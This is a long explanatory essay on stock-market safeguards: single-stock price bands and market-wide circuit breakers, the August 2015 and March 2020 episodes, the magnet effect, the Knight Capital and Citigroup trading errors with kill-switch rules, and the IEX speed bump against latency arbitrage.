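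If the lowest offer drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". It leaves that state if buyers take, or sellers cancel, every offer at that price within 15 seconds. If any offers remain, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which it can extend by another five, and then reopens the stock with an auction. The pause is meant for real changes in the stock's value, and the 15-second wait is meant to keep a brief shortage of orders from triggering one.

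Sometimes the best bid falls below the band while the best offer stays inside it. Nobody can sell to that bidder, but the 15-second clock does not start, so this "straddle state" can last indefinitely unless the exchange decides to pause the stock. Counting each stock once per day, Moise found almost 63,000 straddle states between January and April 2020, compared with fewer than 10,000 limit states.

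A stock that falls steadily may never reach the edge of its band. One that loses 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average, or perhaps 4% below a band centre that lags that average. Both gaps are within a 5% limit, but the stock loses about a quarter of its value in half an hour.

The market-wide rule has no such gap, and its 7% and 13% thresholds can each halt trading once a day. But the rule depends on an accurate S&P 500 index, and the index was inaccurate on 24 August 2015.

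### 24 August 2015

Prices fell sharply before the market opened that Monday, and the E-mini reached its 5% limit. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the main findings of the SEC staff's research note on what followed. At 9:30 a.m., the S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

Exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares. The price bands that trigger pauses were twice as wide as usual for the first 15 minutes of trading, as the rules then required, so even a large fund had to move 10% to reach the edge of its band.

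Arbitrage normally keeps the price of an exchange-traded fund close to the value of the shares it holds. Market makers' programs need current prices for those shares, and that morning many were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days. It had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. Other exchanges were already trading these shares, but the waiting orders were unusually thin.

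In a hypothetical example, each unit of a fund holds one share of A and one of B. Both shares are worth $50 on Friday, so a unit is worth $100. On Monday A trades at $46 and B is not trading. A program that uses B's last price values the unit at $96, but if B might reopen anywhere between $42 and $50, the unit could be worth as little as $88. A cautious market maker therefore bids $88 or less, especially since it cannot sell B to offset what it buys. Anyone who has to sell at that moment gets the low price, and a few such sales can push the fund to the edge of its own price band. Once an exchange pauses the fund, programs that price options on it have no current price for it either. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, described the same weakness in a speech reported by Markets Media. She said that if the market for a fund's holdings becomes disorderly, arbitrage can break down and the fund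 can trade far from its value.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds on which options trade. Exchanges paused 90 of them, including 50 that were paused more than four times and one that was paused 11 times. Options on the paused funds went longer without firm bids and offers than options on the other funds, even when the pauses are excluded. That fits the explanation above, but the paused funds were also the ones in the most trouble, so their options might have lacked quotes even without the pauses.

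Missing share prices cannot have been the only cause. SPY, VOO and IVV all track the S&P 500 and hold essentially the same shares. SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the futures price, with spreads about six times as wide as normal. But IVV strayed far from the futures price, and between its two pauses its spread was more than 250 times as wide as normal. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, also notes that QQQ's price fell as far below the value of its holdings as IVV's did, even though QQQ holds no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

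A shortage of buyers better explains what happened to those two funds. In the opening minutes, order-book depth for exchange-traded products was more than 90% below normal. The pauses then seem to have prolonged the trouble. According to a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's association, an SEC advisory committee meeting heard that market makers had often stayed out of the reopening auctions. A fund that reopens with few buyers can soon hit its price band again. ICI, the fund industry's association, argued that the pauses had worked and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules.

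About 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising, according to Nadig. Limit Up-Limit Down treats rises and falls alike, so it also interrupted the recovery. The delay was expensive for investors with stop-loss orders. InvestmentNews describes a financial adviser whose orders were meant to sell his clients' funds after a 15% fall. They sold at about 30% down, and the clients lost $5.5 million in three minutes.

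Meanwhile, the market-wide halt did not go off. S&P calculated its index from each share's last price on its main exchange, so it used Friday's closing price for every share that had not opened there. The published index fell by only 5.2%, while the value of SPY's holdings at current prices fell by 8%. If S&P had used current prices, the index would probably have crossed the 7% threshold for a halt.

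A halt might not have helped much. It would have started at about 9:34 and lasted until 9:49, by which time the market had recovered without one. But it would have given the New York Stock Exchange time to open trading in the remaining shares, and spared some people from selling at the lowest prices.

### Two short days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after severe falls in share prices the previous year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

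The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the new rule. When trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, the index reached the second threshold in seven minutes. On 7 January it fell through both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

The thresholds were so close together that once the market reopened 5% down, a further fall of about 2.1% was enough to close it. Anyone who needed to sell that day had good reason to sell immediately.

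The US had a similar experience in 1997. On 27 October, a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, about 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. Prices fell quickly after trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the index reached the next threshold, a 550-point fall, which closed the market for the day. Regulators later moved the thresholds much further apart.

### How a halt can attract the price

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, explained why a halt might hasten the fall it is meant to stop. Traders who fear that they will soon be unable to trade bring their trades forward. This is the usual explanation for the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold as they get close to it.

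A small calculation shows the incentive. It illustrates the argument and is not Subrahmanyam's own model. A fund has to sell 1,000 shares today, some now and some later. Selling n shares at once costs it 0.001n² dollars, because larger sales push the price down further. With no risk of a halt, the fund sells 500 each time. Now suppose the market may close for the day before the second sale, and each unsold share costs the fund $2. If the chance of a closure is p, the cheapest plan is to sell

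$$\frac{1000}{2-p}$$

shares now.

| Chance that the market closes | Shares sold now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 25% | 571 |
| 50% | 667 |
| 80% | 833 |

Selling more now lowers the price, which raises p and gives every other fund a reason to sell more too. The result depends on how much a fund loses by not trading. A 15-minute halt does little harm to a fund that has until the evening to trade, so it should cause much less of a rush to sell than closing the market for the day.

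Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found another route to the same effect, through borrowing. Their model has optimistic investors, who borrow to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford, and pessimistic investors, who lend to them. Without a circuit breaker, the price is a weighted average of what the two groups think the market is worth:

$$S = \left(\frac{\omega_A}{S_A} + \frac{\omega_B}{S_B}\right)^{-1}$$

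Here S_A and S_B are the optimists' and pessimists' valuations, and ω_A and ω_B are their shares of total wealth. In the main example of a 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, optimists own 90% of the wealth, and pessimists expect the market's value to grow by 2 percentage points less over the day than optimists do. If the optimists value the market at 100 when the day begins, the pessimists value it at about 98, and the price is about 99.8.

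A halt for the rest of the day changes this, because investors who have borrowed money cannot sell while the market is closed, and a large enough fall in value could leave them owing more than they own. Optimists therefore sell enough shares to repay all their loans by the time the halt begins. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will pay only what they think the shares are worth. Chen and colleagues show that the price must drop to the pessimists' valuation, even though the pessimists own just a tenth of the wealth.

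Everyone in the model can foresee this drop, so optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold. Each piece of bad news then moves the price further than it otherwise would. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility near the threshold is 6%, compared with at most about 3.2% without a circuit breaker. Three quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5%, because the two groups have less time left to disagree about.

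Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as the increase in the chance of reaching the halt threshold that a circuit breaker causes. For a given price, the market is more likely to hit the threshold in the next 10 or 30 minutes if a circuit breaker exists. The difference is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. Very close to the threshold it shrinks again, because the price would almost certainly get there either way.

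Regulators will underestimate how often a circuit breaker would trip if they use price records from before it existed, and they may then set it to halt trading after too small a price move. Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that China should have allowed wider movements than the US because its market was normally more volatile.

The model is more informative about the harms of a halt than about its benefits. It leaves out panic, faulty programs and missing prices, which are the main reasons for having halts, and Chen and colleagues present it as a starting point for others to add such problems. The result also depends on borrowing. If the optimists are rich enough to own the whole market without loans, a circuit breaker can make prices higher and less volatile. In the main model, the market stays closed for the rest of the day, as it did after a 7% fall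 in China but not after a 7% fall in the US.

### March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread. It had done so only once before, in 1997. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reviewed the halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time of halt | After the reopening | S&P 500 at the close |
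|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | Rose to 5.5% down, then fell | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | Rose somewhat, then fell | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | Reopened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Fell further, then rallied | Down 5.2% |

The market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of these days. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm and that the thresholds should stay as they were. The group was not independent, because its members came from the exchanges that run the halts and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms.

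The closing prices do not show that the halts failed. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, people who proposed the first circuit breakers hoped a time-out would keep prices from falling too far, but did not necessarily expect it to change their direction. It is hard to judge from four days whether the halts limited the falls, since nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

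Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's global association, studied trades and quotes around the four halts. On average, share prices steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Traders also tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. But Chen told Vereckey that the data contained "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

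Most of these halts are poor tests of the magnet effect. Three of them began within six minutes of the opening, after the E-mini had hit its 5% limit overnight. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, so traders had no time to see it approaching during regular trading. The 18 March halt was the only one that came after the index had slid towards the threshold for a couple of hours while the market was open.

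The overnight limit in the futures market was part of the problem, because once the E-mini had fallen by 5%, its price could not fall further even if investors thought shares were worth less. In October 2020 CME Group widened the overnight limit to 7%. After a market-wide halt, it now also reopens the futures after ten minutes, five minutes before shares can trade again. Programs that price shares and funds then have a recent futures price to start from, whereas many of the prices used in August 2015 were out of date.

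The working group also recommended that the exchanges make the market-wide rule permanent and test it more thoroughly. A 2022 SEC release describes a proposal that each exchange take part in every industry-wide test and help prepare a report for the SEC after any halt.

### Pauses in single stocks during the same months

Moise studied the Limit Up-Limit Down pauses between January and April 2020 by checking whether each stock's price kept moving in the same direction afterwards. If it did, the earlier movement probably reflected real news, and if it reversed, the stock had probably just run short of buyers or sellers.

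The price reversed after 76% of pauses in large stocks and 79% in the rest. For companies in the S&P 500 the figure was 85%, based on only 55 pauses. Most pauses therefore followed a temporary shortage of orders, which the 15 seconds before each pause were supposed to resolve. The pauses may have given buyers or sellers time to return, or the prices might have recovered anyway.

To estimate the effect of the pauses, Moise compared days when a stock reached the edge of its price band and exchanges paused it with days when it reached the edge but they did not. Trading costs, measured by the gap between trade prices and the midpoint of the spread, were higher with a pause, and the increase was about six times as large for smaller stocks as for large ones. But a stock that avoids a pause by recovering within 15 seconds is likely to be in less trouble than one that doesn't, so some of the difference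 probably existed before the pause.

Moise also looked for the kind of disruption seen in August 2015. SPY keeps trading when an exchange pauses one of the shares it holds, and its price may jump when that share reopens. SPY jumped more on days with more pauses in S&P 500 companies. This link was much weaker, but still present, after Moise controlled for the VIX, which measures how volatile investors expect the market to be.

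### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues tested their model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 by measuring how close the market was to the next threshold. As the market got closer, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The model predicts all of these changes, but ordinary bad news would also produce them to some extent, because a market that has already fallen 6% in a day is likely to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

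By contrast, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading became less aggressive and less volatile as prices neared the threshold, and that falling prices began to recover before the interruption. This was true whether or not the exchange disclosed its threshold. If traders were racing to act before a halt, they should have done so more where they knew the threshold.

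Even the Chinese evidence is mixed. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the halts made prices adjust to news later and increased volatility. Both papers relied on the same two days. When a market's loss grows from 5% to 7% in seven minutes, it looks like a rush to sell, but the same thing could happen if the news was bad and the halt had only postponed the selling.

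The design of the halt probably explains much of the difference between China and the US. The American threshold was further from normal price movements in quiet times, but that doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because prices were moving much more by March 2020. In the first three weeks of February, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7% a day, so the 7% fall that triggered a halt was ten times the usual movement. In the first week of March the average was 3.3%, so the threshold was only about twice the usual movement.

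The next threshold was another 6 points away, and reaching it would have stopped trading for only 15 more minutes. Anyone who didn't trade before a halt could expect another chance soon. If the US had copied China and closed the market 2 points below the first threshold, at 9%, it would have closed early on at least 12 and 16 March. That prospect might have made people sell sooner on the other days too.

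This would also reconcile the model with Clapham's results, since a brief interruption gives traders much less reason to hurry than a closure does. It is still an inference from a few episodes. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a UK government review, warns that market-wide halts are too rare to test reliably.

A different kind of trigger might weaken the magnet effect. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, modelled investors who anticipate a halt and found that the effect is weaker if volatility triggers the halt instead of a fixed fall in price. Chen likewise recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorder. Under such a rule, traders would find it harder to anticipate a halt, but also harder to check whether the exchange had applied the rule fairly.

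### Profiting from a halt

Someone who expects a magnet effect could sell before the rush and buy back when trading resumes. This resembles the predatory trading that Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled, except that the other traders sell because they fear the halt, not because they are short of money. The plan fails if the other traders hold back, as they seem to have done in March 2020. A trader who sold at the threshold on 9 March would have been losing about 1.6% when the index recovered to 5.5% down. Selling before a pause in a single stock looks like an even worse bet, since the price turned back in more than three quarters of Moise's cases.

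That tendency to reverse could help someone who deliberately pushes the price down and buys at the bottom. But manipulators make their first sales at falling prices, so those who trade only with willing buyers would usually lose on the way down much of what they gain on the way up. They need other people to be forced to sell to them at low prices. Stop-loss orders can force such sales, as they did in August 2015, when some investors got half the protection they intended.

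False orders alone cannot easily trigger a Limit Up-Limit Down pause. An offer at the bottom of the band would trade at once with any higher bid, so those bids must first be filled or cancelled. The offer then has to stay unfilled for 15 seconds at a price that many buyers will consider a bargain. Sarao avoided having his orders filled by keeping them several steps away from the best price. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, an order for less than the standard trading unit, usually 100 shares, cannot start the process by itself. These safeguards are weakest in thinly traded stocks, where few buyers are waiting and a small amount of real selling can move the price a long way.

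A manipulator might also want a pause in one share for its effect on the funds and options that depend on it. These become harder to price when an exchange stops trading in the share, and a trader who has prepared for this could exploit the wider spreads. Pausing one share would rarely disturb a fund that holds hundreds. When SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, hit its low in August 2015, shares in most of the index's companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had not yet started trading there. Small funds with few holdings would be easier targets.

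None of these studies identifies a trader who deliberately set off a halt. Moise and the World Federation of Exchanges used records of trades and quotes that do not name the traders, so they could not have told a manipulator from a frightened seller.

Manipulators could also avoid the halts by trading when the rules do not apply. The LULD Plan's price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the market-wide halt covers falls after 9:30 a.m. As trading extends into the night, these rules leave shares unprotected when fewer people are around to notice a false price or buy at a low one. For the E-mini, CME Group applies a moving limit of 3.5% overnight in addition to the 7% limit. The moving limit can respond to a sudden fall long before the stock exchanges open.

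## Knight Capital and the kill switch

When only one firm's program has gone wrong, stopping that program is less disruptive than halting trading for everyone. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, took about 45 minutes to stop its faulty program and lost over $460 million. The fault was in Knight's own code, and nobody had attacked the firm or tried to mislead its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a change made seven years earlier. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

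### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems was an order router called SMARS. It received a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent.

The router once had a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares as child orders traded, and Power Peg stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

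Power Peg no longer counted the shares it had bought, so it did not stop when an order was complete. If a customer wanted 100 shares, Power Peg would buy 100, then another 100, over and over.

In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight deleted the old code everywhere. From 27 July it installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one, and on that server the flag still started Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

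### Forty-five minutes

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on the warning before the market opened.

Seven servers then handled their orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router.

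| | |
|---|---|
| Customers' orders affected | 212 |
| Resulting trades | Over 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Unwanted shares owned at the end | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted short positions at the end | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Loss | Over $460 million |

This is roughly 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each, so a check on the size of individual orders would have flagged nothing unusual.

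The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace, they would have passed that limit within a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account also held positions from other sources.

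The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so more customer orders triggered it.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, but did not find that disconnecting it was technically impossible. Knight seems mainly to have lacked a rule that someone should disconnect the router before looking for the cause.

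The loss was about 7% of the combined value of the unwanted positions. If those positions grew steadily and always cost 7% to unwind, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million. It might have been even smaller, because the attempted fix made the problem worse later on.

Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. The single-stock pauses of the time required a 10% move within five minutes, so a move of that size over 45 minutes would not necessarily have triggered one.

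The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO the following July. The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million fine was the first under its market access rule.

### What the rules would have caught

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject certain orders before they reach the market, including those that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, those with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The text does not mention a kill switch.

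The EU's rules for trading firms, known as RTS 6, do require one. The kill switch provision has applied since January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, so it came too late for Knight and would not have covered an American broker anyway. The European Commission also included several automatic controls that bear on Knight's failures:

| What went wrong at Knight | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
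|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | General duty to manage risk | Review of every material change, but only beforehand |
| Nobody acted on the emails | General duty | Alerts within five seconds, and staff who must respond |
| The router repeated completed orders | Reject apparent duplicates | Disable a program after a set number of repeated executions |
| Positions passed the limit | Reject orders beyond the capital threshold | Block orders that endanger the firm's risk limits |
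| Nobody knew when to disconnect | General duty | A kill switch and a policy for using it |

The third and fourth rows matter most. A capital threshold would have stopped the router within seconds or minutes, depending on its level, even if nobody had found the fault or decided to act.

A switch that only cancels unexecuted orders would have achieved little at Knight, because the router would have replaced them immediately. A firm also has to stop the program sending the orders, and RTS 6 separately requires it to be able to do so. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single switch, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw every order at once.

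Rule 15c3-5 was already in force in August 2012, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not review the others.

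Knight did have one control on the router's prices, but it exempted orders that arrived before the market opened, including all 212 that caused the trouble. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still lists firms that exclude some types of order from their checks or set unreasonable capital thresholds.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading firm had many of the controls that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022 one of its traders wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

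The trader did check the total, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted −1 for the unit price. The total therefore showed as −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, 18 lines at a time. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" in a second window that correctly showed the remaining total of about $196 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of large British financial firms, wrote in its *Final Notice* (2024) that traders could click through such warnings "with ease".

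| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended, after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| No control stopped | $24.6 billion |
| The program sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order, but a hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never introduced one in London.

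The program began selling just before 8:57 a.m. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The program was spreading its sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only a small part of the order when the trader cancelled it at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the covering team phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed the monitoring team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

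The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, on a screen that showed the desk's overall risk, and needed several attempts and about three minutes to cancel. Even someone who has the authority to cancel and knows exactly what is wrong can lose minutes if the controls are awkward to use.

The two regulators together fined Citigroup £61.6 million. It was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority. The authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls before the incident. It found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time and had never followed an order through all of them.

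### Positions that remain

When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. A firm that closes such positions quickly moves prices against itself, but taking longer leaves it exposed to market moves. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for managing open positions after a shutdown, but having a plan does not ensure that there will be buyers.

Switching off a trading program can also create risk. A market maker's program might buy shares and immediately sell futures to protect the firm against a fall in price. If someone stops the program between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without the protection. Firms can reduce this risk by cancelling only the faulty program's orders, if they can identify them.

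### Who presses the switch, and how soon

The person running a program usually understands it best but may be reluctant to stop it, especially while it is making money. RTS 6 therefore requires someone independent of the trader to monitor the program too. Compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be able to contact someone who does. ESMA advises firms that buy programs from a supplier to make sure they can suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

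The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But some firms had not clearly documented who was in charge of those controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked.

Under the European Commission's rules, a trading venue can also use its own kill switch, for instance when its order book contains erroneous duplicate orders. But each venue can monitor only the orders it receives, and Knight's router sent orders to several venues.

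Whoever holds the switch has to act before knowing what is wrong. Suppose the choice is between stopping now and investigating for another minute. If p is the chance that the program is faulty, L the loss from letting a faulty program run for that minute, and C the cost of stopping a healthy one, stopping is better when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If a needless stop would have cost it $1 million (an invented figure), it should have stopped trading as soon as the chance of a fault exceeded 1 in 11. Staff who wait for a diagnosis before stopping will usually wait too long.

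The same formula implies many false alarms. At a threshold of 1 in 11, up to ten of every eleven stops could be needless, and people who keep seeing them will want to loosen the controls. Citigroup's system used to suspend sales of a share if its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, staff raised the limit to 15%. That was reasonable at the time, but the new limit needed an expiry date. Nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken sale two years later, in which this control suspended only eight orders.

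### When many firms switch off together

A firm that stops a faulty program protects itself and usually the market as well. But algorithmic trading firms supply many of the waiting orders in the busiest markets, and if they all stop programs that are working properly after a sharp fall, they remove the buy orders that might have ended it. Some traders withdrew in this way during the Flash Crash of 2010.

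In the toy model of a cascade, k is the further fall that each 1% fall causes. Stopping a seller lowers k, but stopping a buyer raises it, because the same sales then move the price further. Suppose k is 0.9 and the price impact of a sale is inversely proportional to the number of waiting buy orders. If 5% of those orders disappear, k rises to about 0.95 and the final fall nearly doubles. If 10% disappear, k reaches 1 and the fall has no limit.

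RTS 6 requires each firm to be able to shut down its programs without disrupting the market, and ESMA recommends gradual procedures. A market maker could, for example, reduce the size of its orders before withdrawing them. But a firm can test only its own shutdown, and a withdrawal that is harmless alone may do harm if twenty competitors withdraw in the same second. A trading halt avoids this problem by stopping buyers and sellers together.

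Automatic switches also give manipulators another predictable reaction to exploit. Someone who knew that several market makers withdrew after a 3% fall could sell enough to cause that fall, then push the price further at less cost because fewer buyers remained. Firms can make this harder by keeping their thresholds confidential, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen advised large traders to do with their risk rules. Varying the thresholds across firms would also help, so that a single push did not remove all the buyers at once.

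## The IEX speed bump

A speed bump works all day, whereas a kill switch does nothing until a person or an automatic rule triggers it. The best-known speed bump belongs to IEX, a US stock exchange, and delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The delay comes from a coil of optical fibre between the traders and the computer that matches their orders. According to IEX's *The Speed Bump*, the coil was 38 miles long until the exchange moved its main data centre in 2024, and is now 44 miles long to keep the delay the same. Cancellations also go through the coil. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without this delay, so it can learn of a price change before it receives orders from traders reacting to it.

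### A race in microseconds

When a share's price changes on one exchange, orders on other exchanges may stay at the old price for a fraction of a millisecond. These orders are called stale quotes, and racing to trade against them is called latency arbitrage.

In an example from IEX's *Breaking Down M-Peg and D-Peg* (2021), IEX keeps a buy order "pegged" to the highest bid on any US exchange, and that bid, on Exchange A, drops from $10.00 to $9.99. IEX needs roughly 300 microseconds to learn of such a change and move its pegged orders, according to Darden's *Innovations for Fairer Markets in the Era of High-Frequency and Algorithmic Trading*. Suppose a fast trader's sell order reaches IEX after 200 microseconds.

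| Microseconds after the change | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The sell order trades at $10.00 | The sell order enters the coil |
| 300 | IEX is ready to lower the bid, too late | IEX lowers the bid to $9.99 |
| 550 | | The sell order leaves the coil and can get only $9.99 |

The delay keeps the buyer from paying a cent a share too much. Even if a trader next door to IEX learned of the change instantly, the trader's order would arrive at 350 microseconds, which is 50 microseconds too late.

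This works because IEX itself moves the pegged order and does not have to send a message through the coil. The coil does not protect a trader who has posted an order at a fixed price, because it delays that trader's cancellation too. If the fast trader's order reaches the coil at 200 microseconds and the cancellation at 260, they leave it at 550 and 610, and the fast trader still trades before the cancellation takes effect. The SEC noted in a 2020 order in the Federal Register that the speed bump by itself did nothing for fixed-price orders.

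IEX therefore added a formula called the Signal, which predicts when a price is about to change. If four of eight exchanges are bidding the best price and three of them suddenly stop, the bid will probably fall. The Signal then switches on for two milliseconds or until the price changes. While it is on, IEX moves certain fixed-price orders one cent out of the way. The delay gives IEX time to do this before a fast trader's order arrives.

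### Auctions instead of a queue

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame these races on continuous trading, in which an exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival. When public news moves a price, the owner of a stale quote tries to cancel it while everyone else tries to trade with it. If the owner is one of eleven equally fast firms, it wins only one race in eleven. Firms that post quotes must widen their spreads to recover these losses, and every firm has a reason to pay for a little more speed.

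Budish and colleagues found that some prices move together over periods a person could follow but not over very short intervals. Two investments that track the same index rise together over a minute, but within a given millisecond one has moved and the other has not. Faster technology shortens that gap but doesn't end the race, because the first trader to exploit the gap still wins.

Their alternative is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, then fills as many as it can at a single price. Budish and colleagues suggested an interval of one second in the 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the version published in 2015. With a tenth of a second, a trader who is five microseconds faster than a rival gains from it only if the news falls within a particular five-microsecond window, a chance of one in 20,000. If several traders catch a stale bid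 of $10.00 for shares now worth $9.99, they have to compete on price, which pushes the auction price down towards $9.99.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also predicted that auctions would deepen the order book and so make small flash crashes less likely. A deeper book does lower k in the toy model of a cascade. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites an opposite proposal by Kyle and Lee for fully continuous exchanges, where traders buy or sell in a steady flow over time. Either reform would mean rebuilding the exchanges and the traders' systems, whereas a speed bump is easy to add.

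### What the races cost in London

Ordinary order-book data show who won a race but not who else competed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore used the messages that firms had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The 2.2 billion messages covered the shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

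The study found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. They accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

An average race was worth about half a price step. Averaged over all trading, races cost roughly 0.5 basis points, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market without such races would be 17% cheaper for people who trade against waiting orders. Their estimate that races cost about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets is less certain, because it extrapolates from one exchange.

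### Who has to wait

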